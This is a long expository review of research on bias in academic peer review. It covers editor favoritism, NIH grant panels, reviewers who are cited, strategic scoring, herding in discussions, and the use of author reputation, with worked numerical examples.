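In February 2018, the journals adopted a policy on non-financial conflicts of interest. Under editors appointed afterward, publications by the editors' former coauthors increased less than before, while those by other authors increased about as much. This is consistent with the policy having reduced favoritism. However, the study did not compare these journals with similar ones that had no new policy, and publications from the editors' former institutions showed no significant change.

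Neveu and Neveu had no data on how many papers each author submitted. Scientists may send more work to a journal once they know someone there, even if the editor gives them no advantage. Neveu and Neveu argue that this can explain little of the result, because about as many former coauthors published only before the editor's appointment as published only after it. But favoritism should also have increased the number who published only afterward, so the comparison counts equally against their own explanation. The timing makes it more plausible that the editor played a role, but the study cannot show whether editors accepted weaker papers.

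### Favoritism or better information

A reviewer who favors applicants in the same research area may be biased, or may be better at recognizing which of them are good. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) separated these effects using records of almost 100,000 NIH grant applications. She counted an applicant as related to a panel member if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

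Good applicants are likely to have more citations from panel members, so comparing applicants with and without such citations would be misleading. Li instead used the difference between permanent members of NIH panels, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Suppose three panel members have cited each of two applicants, but two of the first applicant's three are permanent and only one of the second's is. If the mix of permanent and temporary members who cite an applicant is unrelated to quality, any systematic difference in success between such applicants comes from the greater influence of permanent members.

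Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, the estimate in the version published in 2017 was 2.2%. This is an average effect, and it does not show whether favoritism or knowledge was the cause.

To find out, Li looked at whether the effect depended on an application's quality. Favoritism helps strong and weak applications alike, whereas better information helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. An invented example shows the difference:

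| Influence of a related reviewer | Weak application's chance | Strong application's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% |
| Favoritism only | 20% | 30% |
| Better information only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 15% | 35% |

In the last row, favoritism raises the average chance by five points, and better information widens the gap between weak and strong applications from 10 points to 20. A regression can estimate both at once:

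chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + dQR

Here Q is the application's quality relative to the average, and R is the number of related permanent members, with the total number of related members held constant. The coefficient c measures favoritism, and d measures how much more closely funding follows quality when related permanent members are present.

This requires a measure of quality even for applications that NIH rejected. Applicants for large NIH grants often submit nearly finished research, which they may publish without the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterward, too early for the grant to have affected them, and used the papers' citations to measure the quality of the applications.

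Li found that panels favored related applicants, but also that the link between quality and funding was more than 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. She estimated that if panels had treated these applicants as unrelated, the research NIH funded would have been 2 to 3% worse, as measured by publications and citations. Panels would have shown less favoritism but made more mistakes about which projects were good. In the abstract of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li says more cautiously that the benefits of expertise only weakly outweigh the harm from bias.

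However, citations may reflect the same sympathies as the panel's votes. If a permanent member belongs to a large group of researchers who cite one another, the projects the member favors will also look better by Li's measure. Some of what looks like better information may then be a shared preference.

The estimate also leaves out how people respond to bias. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li told Love that researchers who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their work and applications. In an article from the American Economic Association, she warned that a field that looks like a club may put off minority students and those from rural institutions, whose applications panels would then never see.

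At the medical school that Boudreau and colleagues studied, by contrast, specialists gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The two studies measured different things. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by matching keywords, so a close reviewer could be someone who thought the applicant's approach was wrong. A panel member who has cited an applicant has usually found the work useful. The medical school also hid applicants' names and had no panel discussion in which a member could argue for a favored applicant.

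### Reviewers who find their own work cited

Reviewers can see whether a paper cites their own work, even when the conference hides the authors' names. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such citations raise scores at two double-blind conferences, ICML 2020 (machine learning) and EC 2021 (economics and computation). They compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing it.

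At EC, being cited was associated with a score 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, the main estimate was 0.16 points on a six-point scale. A stricter analysis, which compared only reviewers who matched on all these characteristics, gave an estimate of 0.42 points, but only 60 papers qualified.

Reviewers whom a paper does not cite may have a legitimate complaint, because they are the most likely to notice that it overlooked their work. Stelmakh and colleagues read the reviews to look for such cases. Reviewers at EC flagged missing references in 110 reviews, but only three of those reviews were of papers that had left out the reviewer's own work in a way that justified a lower score. The effect remained after the researchers removed those papers.

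It is harder to rule out that a reviewer sincerely thinks a paper is more important because it builds on research the reviewer considers promising. This would be another case of intellectual proximity, even if the reviewer doesn't care about the extra citation. An experiment could separate this effect from a desire for citations by randomly adding a harmless citation of the reviewer to some copies of a paper.

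The effect on a paper's chances is probably small. A one-point increase from a single reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so a 0.23-point increase would move it up by roughly 2.5%. Authors may still think extra citations are worth adding. In a 2017 survey by Eric Fong and Allen Wilhite, more than 40% of authors said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for requesting them.

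### Why a competitor may mark others down

Rivalry can push scores in the opposite direction. Suppose four authors each submit a paper to a conference that will accept two, and each author scores the other three papers out of ten. If everyone is honest, Ada's paper gets an average of 9, Ben's 8, Cleo's 7 and Dan's 5. Cleo cannot raise her own score, but she can give Ben a 4 instead of an 8. Ben's average then falls to 6.7, and the conference accepts Cleo's paper instead of his.

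Ben can protect himself by giving Cleo a 3 instead of a 7. If Dan then gives both of them a 0, the weakest paper gets in:

| Paper | Everyone honest | Cleo marks Ben down | Ben marks Cleo down too | Dan marks both down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben's | 8 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Cleo's | 7 | 7 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Dan's | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Accepted** | Ada, Ben | Ada, Cleo | Ada, Ben | Ada, Dan |

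The incentive comes from the limited number of places. If the conference accepted every paper with an average score of at least 7, Cleo's paper would get in anyway, and she would gain nothing by hurting Ben's.

The temptation to reject competing papers should be weaker at a large conference. A reviewer who gets five papers rejected frees at most five places, which helps only if the reviewer's own paper is among the next five below the cutoff. The benefit is larger if organizers compare papers in small batches, or if the reviewer wants to delay a rival's discovery even when doing so won't help their own paper get accepted.

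Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested the effect of competition in a laboratory. According to The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 participants created pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. In the competitive version, artists accepted by the same exhibition shared its reward, whereas in the other, one artist's success did not reduce another's payment.

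Competition made the pictures more diverse, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reports that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition, but the accepted ones were no better, probably because rivals marked down some good pictures. Outside raters made the quality comparison, so it does not depend on the participants' own scores.

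The experiment shows that people will score strategically when they benefit from it. It is weaker evidence of how often scientists do so, because its participants had no professional reputation to protect and did not have to defend a score with a written report that an editor would read.

*Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (2011), by Stefan Thurner and Rudolf Hanel, simulates what would happen if some scientists did behave this way. Two referees judge each paper, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides whether it is accepted. Competent referees accept good papers and reject poor ones. Selfish referees reject papers better than their own work because those papers might draw attention away from it. Other referees judge at random. Thurner and Hanel found that when each type makes up about a third of referees, peer review hardly selects for quality.

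In a simplified calculation, equal numbers of referees are competent, selfish and random. Competent referees accept an excellent paper, selfish ones reject it, and random ones accept it half the time, so it has a 50% chance of acceptance. A mediocre paper has the same chance, because competent referees reject it and selfish ones accept it. This result depends on selfish referees rejecting nearly everything better than their own work, but real rivals may be jealous of only a few papers in their specialty, and editors may learn to ignore their reviews.

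### Authors who must review

There is little direct evidence of strategic scoring at conferences, although many large AI conferences now require authors to help review. In 2016, the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) recruited volunteer reviewers from among its authors. Nihar Shah and colleagues found that these volunteers and the invited reviewers gave similar average scores. This is only weak evidence against strategic scoring, because many invited reviewers had also submitted papers and so had the same incentive to score strategically.

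A better test would compare the scores a reviewer gives to papers that compete with their own and to papers that don't. Even then, a rival may score a competing paper harshly because they know the subject better. Organizers can seldom tell from a single report whether a low score is strategic or sincere.

Authors can also cooperate instead of competing. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described a group of authors who secretly arranged to review one another's conference papers and gave them high scores. These reviewers had both a personal tie to the authors and a stake in the result. Hiding names does not prevent such arrangements, because the authors can tell one another which papers are theirs.

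### Separating reviewers from their own competition

Organizers can remove the incentive to mark down rivals if they divide participants into groups, have everyone judge only work from other groups, and fix in advance the number of places each group receives. Noga Alon and colleagues analyzed this idea in *Sum of Us* (2011), a paper on how a community can select some of its own members.

In the four-author example, suppose Ada and Dan form one group, Ben and Cleo form the other, and each group gets one place. Cleo's scores now affect only whether Ada or Dan gets in. Her own paper competes only with Ben's, and only Ada and Dan score those two. Her reviews can't affect her own result, so she has no reason to be dishonest.

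The conference has to fix the places before anyone submits a score. If it instead ranked all four papers together, Cleo could still improve her position by marking down Ada and Dan.

When each group has a fixed number of places, the conference may reject a better paper because the best papers are in the same group. If Ada and Ben form one group and Cleo and Dan the other, the conference accepts Ada's and Cleo's papers, although Ben's is better than Cleo's. One of the three ways to split the four authors into pairs leads to this mistake. With many papers and places, random groups are likely to be similar in quality, so the loss is usually much smaller.

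For a large conference, losing expertise may be a bigger problem. If reviewers are split into two equal groups, about half of them cannot review a given paper, and the best expert on it may be in that half. In a small specialty, there may be no good substitute. Organizers could put people who work on the same topic in different groups so that they can review one another's papers, but coauthors have to stay together because they share a stake in their paper. Where collaborations link most of a specialty, there may be no good way to divide it. Li's results suggest that losing close experts could lower the quality of accepted papers, even if the remaining reviewers are completely honest.

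Dividing participants also doesn't prevent bias from other relationships. A reviewer can still favor a former student in another group or a paper that cites the reviewer's work, and two authors in different groups can still trade high scores. NIH similarly sends panel members' own applications to a different panel, so members don't compete directly with the applications they judge. But the panels in Li's study still favored applicants whose work their members had cited.

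## Trials of how reviewers respond to other people's verdicts

On grant panels and at many conferences, reviewers read one another's reports before giving their final scores, and their scores usually move closer together. A reviewer may change a score because a colleague pointed out a flaw, or just to avoid disagreeing with the group. Scores converge in both cases, so convergence alone can't show whether discussion improves decisions.

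A better clue to whether discussion corrects mistakes is whether separate groups that discuss the same work reach the same answer. In 2000, Hofer and colleagues had pairs of reviewers discuss the quality of hospital care. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports that agreement rose within pairs after discussion but not between pairs. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies of grant review in which different panels agreed less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it.

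To isolate conformity, an experimenter has to change the social signal while keeping the information about the paper the same. For example, the same reviewers can speak in a different order or without knowing one another's names. Neither change should matter if reviewers respond only to arguments. An experimenter can also show reviewers an invented verdict, but the results are harder to interpret because reviewers who believe the verdict is real may reasonably treat it as evidence.

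### Who speaks first

In earlier laboratory studies, the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' prior opinions. But people who choose to speak first may be more assertive, and might have persuaded the group whenever they spoke. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore randomized whose opinion opened the discussion at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference.

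They selected 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For 755, they asked the reviewer who gave the highest score to start the discussion, and later asked the one who gave the lowest to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Similar reviewers therefore took part in both groups, and the main difference was who went first. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second.

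The conference accepted 21% of papers when a positive reviewer was asked to open the discussion and 25% when a negative reviewer was asked. Herding toward the first speaker would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from an acceptance rate 8 percentage points higher when negative reviewers were asked to 1 point higher when positive reviewers were. Many reviewers ignored the request, so the effect of who actually spoke first could be about twice as large, but any herding toward a positive opener must still have been small.

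The spread of scores for a typical paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average hardly changed. Reviewers could read everyone's reports before the discussion, so they already knew the first speaker's verdict. The trial is good evidence that speaking order matters little in this setting, but it did not test whether reviewers herd toward the majority.

### Sticking to a first score

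Reviewers might also change their scores too little because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. At NeurIPS 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. Reviewers may have been attached to their first scores, or the replies may not have been persuasive.

In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) had 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, review the same fake paper. Half saw its main result as an animated graph, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their reviews. Because the fault was technical,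 they had no reason to hold it against the paper's authors. Without anchoring, their revised scores should have matched those of the first group.

| Average score | Frozen graph | After the correction | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring, but the overall scores are weak evidence against it. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the remaining gap is nearly 0.6 points, which is more than the frozen graph had initially lowered the paper's score. The scores for evidence are more informative because the gap in those scores closed completely, although some anchoring is still possible.

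Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who had seen the frozen graph changed their overall score, so a low rate of score changes after authors reply does not necessarily mean that reviewers are anchored. Liu and colleagues ran the trial in private video calls and deliberately excluded one social pressure found at conferences, where reviewers may defend their original scores to save face if colleagues can see them.

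### Knowing who the other reviewers are

At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Rastogi and colleagues randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in only one group could see the names of the other reviewers assigned to the same paper.

Anonymous reviewers wrote slightly more discussion posts per assigned paper than named reviewers (0.53 against 0.46, p = 0.051). Most of the difference came from senior reviewers, who averaged 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Junior reviewers posted about equally often either way (0.58 and 0.57), although people often expect anonymity to encourage them. A language model rated the two groups' posts as equally polite, and reviewers who answered a survey reported similar experiences.

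To measure deference, the team took the papers that had both senior and junior reviewers and checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision. A senior reviewer's score was closest for 50% of papers when reviewers knew one another's names and 40% when they did not. A junior reviewer's score was closest for 25% of papers with names known and 29% without, and the rest were ties. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

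The person who made the decision could see the reviewers' names in both groups, so that person's respect for seniority alone cannot explain the difference. Reviewers deferring to one another could explain it. But senior reviewers happened to have a slightly larger share of the assignments in the group with visible names (63% against 60%), which may explain part of the result. The result was just below the usual threshold and the trial tested several outcomes, so this is only modest evidence of deference.

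### Scores from invented colleagues

*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment in a 2017 competition for research ideas in medicine. The researchers recruited 277 medical school faculty to score 47 proposals from 1 to 8. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other anonymous reviewers, that were all higher or all lower than their own. They could then change their score. The organizers based the awards on the initial scores, so the invented ones didn't affect anyone's funding.

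Reviewers who saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers changed their own scores in 47% of cases, and all but one of these changes were toward the invented scores. Nobody changed their scores in a small control group that saw only their own scores again. It made no difference whether the other reviewers were supposedly from the same discipline. Since everyone was anonymous, reviewers had little reason to change a score to please colleagues.

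By one standard, the reviewers gave other people's opinions too little weight, not too much. Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal a 4 and learns that three others gave it an average of 7. If all four judgments are equally reliable, the best estimate is their average, 6.25. Yet more than half of the reviewers kept their original scores, and most of those who changed them moved by only one point. They may, however, have thought that the organizers wanted independent opinions to average.

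Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, especially on proposals with mostly male reviewers, although women and men had reported similar confidence in their initial scores. Women's initial scores were also about as close to the other reviewers' real scores as men's were, so there is no sign that they needed more correction. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. If panel members all revise their scores in this way, the final average will be closer to the initial opinions of men and eminent scientists, even if every vote counts equally.

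### Why low scores could make a panel conservative

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined these data with a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for awards of up to $50,000. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, both relative to reviewers who saw similar scores. The team concluded that negative information has more influence than positive information.

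The comparison is not fully randomized, because reviewers who gave the top score can only see lower ones, and those who gave the bottom score can only see higher ones. In the first experiment, reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. Reviewers who give a very low score may have found a serious flaw and be surer of their judgment. Among reviewers with middle scores, who could see either higher or lower ones, the changes were closer in size (0.63 points down and 0.56 up). Adjusting for the original score widened the gap (0.66 down and 0.50 up), but the difference could still be due to chance.

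Reviewers' explanations of their decisions also give the conclusion some support. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, often its weaknesses, compared with 74% when they had seen higher scores. Most of the other comments were statements like "I stand by my initial score."

If low scores do have more influence, discussion could favor safe projects. Suppose three reviewers give a risky project 9, 9 and 3, and a safe one 7, 7 and 6. The risky project has the higher average, 7 compared with 6.7. If the two reviewers who gave it a 9 each drop a point after seeing the 3, and the third doesn't move, its average falls to 6.3, below the safe project's.

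This argument depends on risky projects dividing reviewers more than safe ones do. Lane and colleagues did not measure risk, and the studies of novelty at the medical school and at the journals did not find more disagreement about novel work.

The discussions at ICML 2020 also gave no sign that low scores had more influence than high ones. Positive reviewers who opened a discussion lowered their scores by 0.10 points on average, while negative ones raised theirs by 0.20. But the reviewers had also read the authors' replies, which may have raised some scores and hidden a downward effect of the discussions.

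### A paper with a rejection behind it

Several computer science conferences have asked authors to declare whether another conference has already rejected their paper. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested how knowing about a rejection affects novice reviewers. They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, and offered those who wrote good reviews a place among ICML's reviewers. The 133 participants reviewed 19 papers. For about half of the participants, a short checklist on the first page stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before, whether or not it had.

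Reviewers who saw the statement gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Of the four specific ratings, quality fell the most and originality the least. The reviewers were no less confident in their judgments.

Some caution about a rejected paper is reasonable. Suppose 25% of submissions are strong, and a conference accepts half of the strong ones and 10% of the others. About 16% of the papers it rejects will be strong, so a rejection is a sign of weakness, but not a very reliable one. Reviewers who read the paper have much better evidence and should rely less on the rejection. If they don't, one conference's mistake will lower the paper's chances at the next.

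More experienced reviewers might be less affected. But novices matter too, since about a third of reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 were graduate students.

### Why only some trials found an effect

The two trials with null results gave reviewers little or no new information about other people's opinions. Liu and colleagues tested reviewers who worked alone, and the ICML reviewers could read one another's reports regardless of who spoke first. Reviewers who saw invented scores learned that several people all disagreed with them, and the novices learned that a committee had rejected the paper. Neither group saw reasons for these verdicts, so they had to decide how far to trust them without checking the reasoning. The names at UAI were a weaker signal, because reviewers could see whose opinion they were reading but did not learn of a new verdict.

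The experiments with invented scores measured how much individual reviewers changed their scores, while the main outcome at ICML was whether papers were accepted. Reviewers at ICML also changed their scores, but the increases offset the decreases. Individual conformity can therefore be common even when it has little effect on which papers are accepted.

None of these trials shows whether reacting to other people's verdicts leads to better decisions. Boudreau finds the same gap in field experiments on peer review generally, which show more clearly that reviewers change their behavior than that their judgment improves. A trial could test this by giving the same papers to two separate panels and letting reviewers see the scores of others on their own panel for a random half of the papers. If sharing scores corrects mistakes, the two panels should agree more often on that half. Both panels could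 still be wrong, but conformity within each panel would not explain why they agreed with each other.

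## Theory and outcome tests of whether relying on reputation is bias

A well-known name, like a colleague's score, gives a reviewer a clue to a paper's quality that isn't in the paper. Using a group's average to help judge one of its members is called statistical discrimination. The argument for it is that a reviewer who ignores a real difference between groups will make bigger mistakes on average.

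### How much a name should count

Suppose papers from one institution have an average quality of 6 and papers from another an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 at each. A reviewer's reading of a paper is its true quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Two papers, one from each institution, both read as 6. If quality and error follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

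estimate = (1 − w) × institution's average + w × reading

The weight w is the share of the variation in readings within an institution that comes from real differences in quality. Quality and error vary equally in this example, so w is 1/2, and the best estimates are 6 for the first paper and 5.5 for the second. The second paper's reading was one point above its institution's average, and on average half of a difference like that is error.

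A name should count for more when reviewers are less accurate. The correlation between two reviewers' readings of papers from the same institution would be w, which is 0.5 here, but the meta-analysis that Aczel and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.34. If w were 0.34, the best estimate for the second paper would be 5.34.

A difference in scores when names are swapped doesn't show that reviewers reasoned badly, though people often conclude that it does. If reviewers give identical text a 6 under one name and a 5.5 under another, the name made a difference, but a perfect reasoner would give those same scores. The experimenter knows that the text is the same, while each reviewer sees only one version and is unsure how good it is. The reviewers who preferred Huber and colleagues' finance paper under a Nobel laureate's name may have been using a sensible clue. It is harder to defend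 those who also thought better of its figures, which they could see for themselves.

To show bad reasoning, an experimenter would have to compare the gap in scores with the real difference between the groups. In this example, no amount of noise could justify a gap of more than one point.

### Counting the same reputation three times

A panel can give reputation too much weight even if every member reasons correctly. Suppose three reviewers independently read each paper as 6. Their readings together deserve three times the weight of the institution's average, so the best estimate for the second paper is (5 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4, or 5.75. But if each reviewer adjusts for reputation before reporting a score, all three report 5.5. An editor who averages these reports also gets 5.5, because the institution's average has been counted three times instead of once.

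| Three readings of 6 | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation counted once | 6 | 5.75 |
| Each reviewer adjusts, and the editor averages | 6 | 5.5 |
| The editor then adjusts the average again | 6 | 5.375 |

Adding reviewers does not help. If thirty reviewers each rate the second paper 6 before adjusting their scores, the best estimate is 5.97, but their adjusted scores still average 5.5.

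*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes the general problem that someone combining forecasts, like an editor combining reviews, cannot separate what all the forecasters know from what each found out alone. Any weight on a forecast therefore applies to both, and a simple average gives too little weight to private information, which in peer review is what each reviewer learned from reading the submission. The loss is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because three similar readings add less information than three independent ones.

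One remedy is to hide names from the reviewers and let the editor take reputation into account once. Ordinary double-blind review makes this possible, since the editor still sees the names.

### Objections to treating reputation as evidence

One objection is that reputation partly reflects earlier favoritism. Suppose papers from both institutions average 5.5 in quality, but reviewers believe the averages are 6 and 5. If a journal accepts every paper with an estimated quality of at least 6, it will accept about 36% of the first institution's papers and 14% of the second's. Anyone who judges the institutions by their publications will then think the reviewers were right. Less prominent work can fare worse even without a mistaken belief. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove under minimal assumptions that impartial editorial procedures put less prominent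 research programs at a disadvantage for purely statistical reasons.

Another objection is that journals owe authors a judgment of their own work. Suppose again that the averages really are 6 and 5, and consider a paper with a true quality of 7. If it comes from the first institution, it needs a reading of at least 6, which it will get 84% of the time. If it comes from the second, it needs a reading of at least 7, which it will get 50% of the time. The reviewer's estimates are as accurate as possible on average, but an unusually good paper from the second institution is less likely to be accepted because its author's colleagues do weaker work.

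In this example, hiding names is fairer and barely lowers the quality of accepted papers. If each institution submits half of the papers and reviewers see the names, the journal accepts 50% of the first institution's papers and 8% of the second's, with an average quality of 6.53. If it hides the names and accepts the same number of papers, the rates are 41% and 17%, and the average quality is 6.49. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* similarly concluded from real submissions that names did not improve reliability or validity enough to justify the risk of unfairness.

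Finally, the case for statistical discrimination covers only accurate beliefs. A reviewer who thinks the second institution averages 4 rather than 5 will wrongly estimate its paper at 5 instead of 5.5. Such beliefs may be badly wrong. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write CVs for invented academics. The CVs exaggerated real differences between prestigious and other universities, and reversed the pattern for tenure.

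### An editor who knows some of the authors

In 2018 the philosopher Remco Heesen analyzed an editor who favors familiar authors but cares only about quality. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* works through a numerical version of his model. Authors' average quality varies around 0, each paper's quality varies around its author's average, and the reviewers' combined estimate varies around the paper's true quality, all with a standard deviation of 1. The editor accepts a paper if its expected quality is above 2. If the editor knows the author, the editor also knows that author's average.

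The authors the editor knows are no better as a group than the others, yet the editor accepts 5.12% of their papers and 4.16% of the rest. Extra information raises some of the editor's estimates and lowers others. At a selective journal, raising the estimates gets some papers accepted that would otherwise have been rejected, while lowering them mostly affects papers that the editor would have rejected anyway.

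Being known to the editor helps only good authors. An author whose typical paper is exactly at the acceptance threshold has a 50% chance of acceptance if the editor knows them and 24% if not. An author of average ability has a 0.2% chance if known and 1.7% if not.

Heesen concludes that this kind of favoritism gives readers better papers but wrongs good authors whom the editor does not know, and recommends hiding names from editors too. The benefit to readers is larger in laboratory science, where they have to trust that the authors did the experiment as described, than in mathematics, where they can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. Knowledge of individual authors can improve the selection of papers, but prejudice against a group makes it worse, so showing editors the names could be good or bad overall.

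*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* replies that the editor can keep the information and still be fair by spending less reviewing effort on familiar authors. If the editor gets two reports on each unfamiliar author's paper but only one on each familiar author's, both groups have an acceptance rate of 4.16%. However, this doesn't equalize the chances of the individual authors Heesen was worried about. An author whose typical paper is exactly at the bar would still have a 50% chance of acceptance if the editor knew them and 24% if not.

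### The outcome test and its main flaw

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. An outcome test applies the same logic to the papers a journal accepts.

The test works well for the reviewers who wrongly believed that two equal institutions had averages of 6 and 5. Accepted papers from the second institution would average 6.6 in quality, compared with 6.2 for the first, because they had to meet a higher standard. Measuring the quality of accepted papers would therefore reveal the mistake, whereas counting publications would seem to confirm the reviewers' belief.

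But the test can also find bias where there is none. When the averages really are 6 and 5, reviewers with accurate beliefs require an expected quality of 6 from both institutions. The accepted papers then average 6.56 for the first institution and 6.32 for the second. The prestigious institution's average is higher because it has more papers far above the bar, but the difference makes it look as if that institution faced a higher bar. A fair comparison would use only marginal papers, the ones that barely got in, and those have the same expected quality at both institutions.

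This flaw is called infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) illustrates it with a bank that lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. One group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and another 64%, although the bank applies the same rule to both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzed records of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the flaw can produce misleading results in practice.

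The outcome test also defines bias differently from impartiality. Reviewers who use reputation accurately pass it if the analyst looks at marginal papers, but reviewers who ignore names can fail it. Reviewers who ignore names would give both papers in the first example a 6, but papers like the first would have an average quality of 6 and papers like the second 5.5, so the reviewers would appear to have been too hard on the prestigious institution.

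### Favoritism or a search for good papers

Laband and Piette (1994), in *Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers*, applied this reasoning to economics journals whose editors had published papers by colleagues and former graduate students. They found that editors occasionally published substandard papers by people they knew, but on balance used their connections to find high-impact papers. Laband and Piette concluded that what many scholars see as favoritism makes the market for scientific knowledge more efficient.

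The citations match what Heesen's model predicts for an editor who cares only about quality, but they do not rule out favoritism. An editor's contacts may submit some outstanding papers that raise the average citation count, while the editor also accepts weak ones as a favor. Li's study of NIH panels found that favoritism and better information can coexist.

### Prominent economists

In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched accepted and rejected submissions at four leading economics journals to their later citations. Editors followed the referees' recommendations closely, and those recommendations strongly predicted citations. But among papers with the same recommendations and publication status, those by highly published authors received more citations.

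If citations measure quality, referees and editors were too hard on prominent authors, which is the opposite of prestige bias. But fame may also attract citations, as Merton argued. If so, the referees may have judged prominent authors correctly or even too generously, and the citation gap cannot show which.

The gap could also arise if referees judged only the text. Papers by authors with strong records would then tend to be better than other papers with the same recommendation, just as the two papers that both read as 6 had different expected quality. Giving extra credit for the author's record would then have helped an editor who wanted the most citations, but it would not have been impartial.

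Editors gave extra weight to the recommendations of highly published referees, although these predicted citations no better than other referees' recommendations did. Editors may have assumed that successful researchers are better judges. They may also have valued something in these referees' reports that citations do not measure.

### Women's papers in economics

*Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2020) used nearly 30,000 submissions to economics journals to test whether women face a higher bar. Male and female referees differed no more over women's papers than over men's, so men were no harsher on women than female referees were, though both could have been too harsh. Papers written only by women had about 25% more citations than similar papers by men with the same referee evaluations. Economists in a survey believed that women get about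 6% fewer citations for work of equal quality. If they are right, the gap in quality is even larger than the gap in citations.

Editors mostly followed the referees. In a 2019 working paper, Card and colleagues estimate that if editors had weighted gender to maximize citations, they would have invited revisions of 18.5% of the papers written only by women, instead of 12.3%. The working paper's headline figure of 6 percentage points comes from this difference. For the average woman economist, most of whose papers have a male coauthor, the rate would have risen only from 14.3% to 15.9%. The published version's headline figure is 1.7 points for papers with female authors.

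The citation gap may reflect a higher bar for women, or women may write more of the kinds of paper that attract citations. Card and colleagues examined 1,719 published papers and found that women's papers had more data and less formal theory. Adjusting for these differences reduced the citation premium for papers written only by women from about 13% to 9%, but both estimates are too imprecise to show how much content matters.

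The comparison also holds authors' earlier publications constant, and the gap depends on this choice because women in the sample had published less. If women's earlier papers had to meet a higher standard, a woman with the same record as a man would tend to be the stronger researcher. Some of the gap would then result from how women were treated in the past rather than how current referees treat them.

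Noisy but impartial referees could also explain part of the citation gap. If women's submissions are better on average, some of that difference will remain among papers with equal evaluations. But the gap was about 27% across all submissions, before accounting for evaluations, and 25% among refereed papers with equal evaluations. It should have shrunk much more if referees had recognized the extra quality even roughly. The two samples differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that referees either undervalued women's work or did not care about whatever attracted the citations.

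Women's papers may also improve more after the first reports. *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing* (Popov, 2025) cites evidence that female economists spend more time revising their papers and that referees spend more time reviewing them. If they do improve more, citations to the final version would make it look as if referees had underrated the original. But tougher refereeing might itself cause the extra work.

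### Combining two tests at a machine learning conference

Gaebler and Goel propose inferring that a group faced a higher bar only if both its acceptance rate was lower and its accepted members did better. If two groups face the same bar, the one that submits weaker work will have a lower acceptance rate, but its accepted papers will not be better. The group that submits stronger work may have better accepted papers, but its acceptance rate will not be lower, so neither group meets both conditions.

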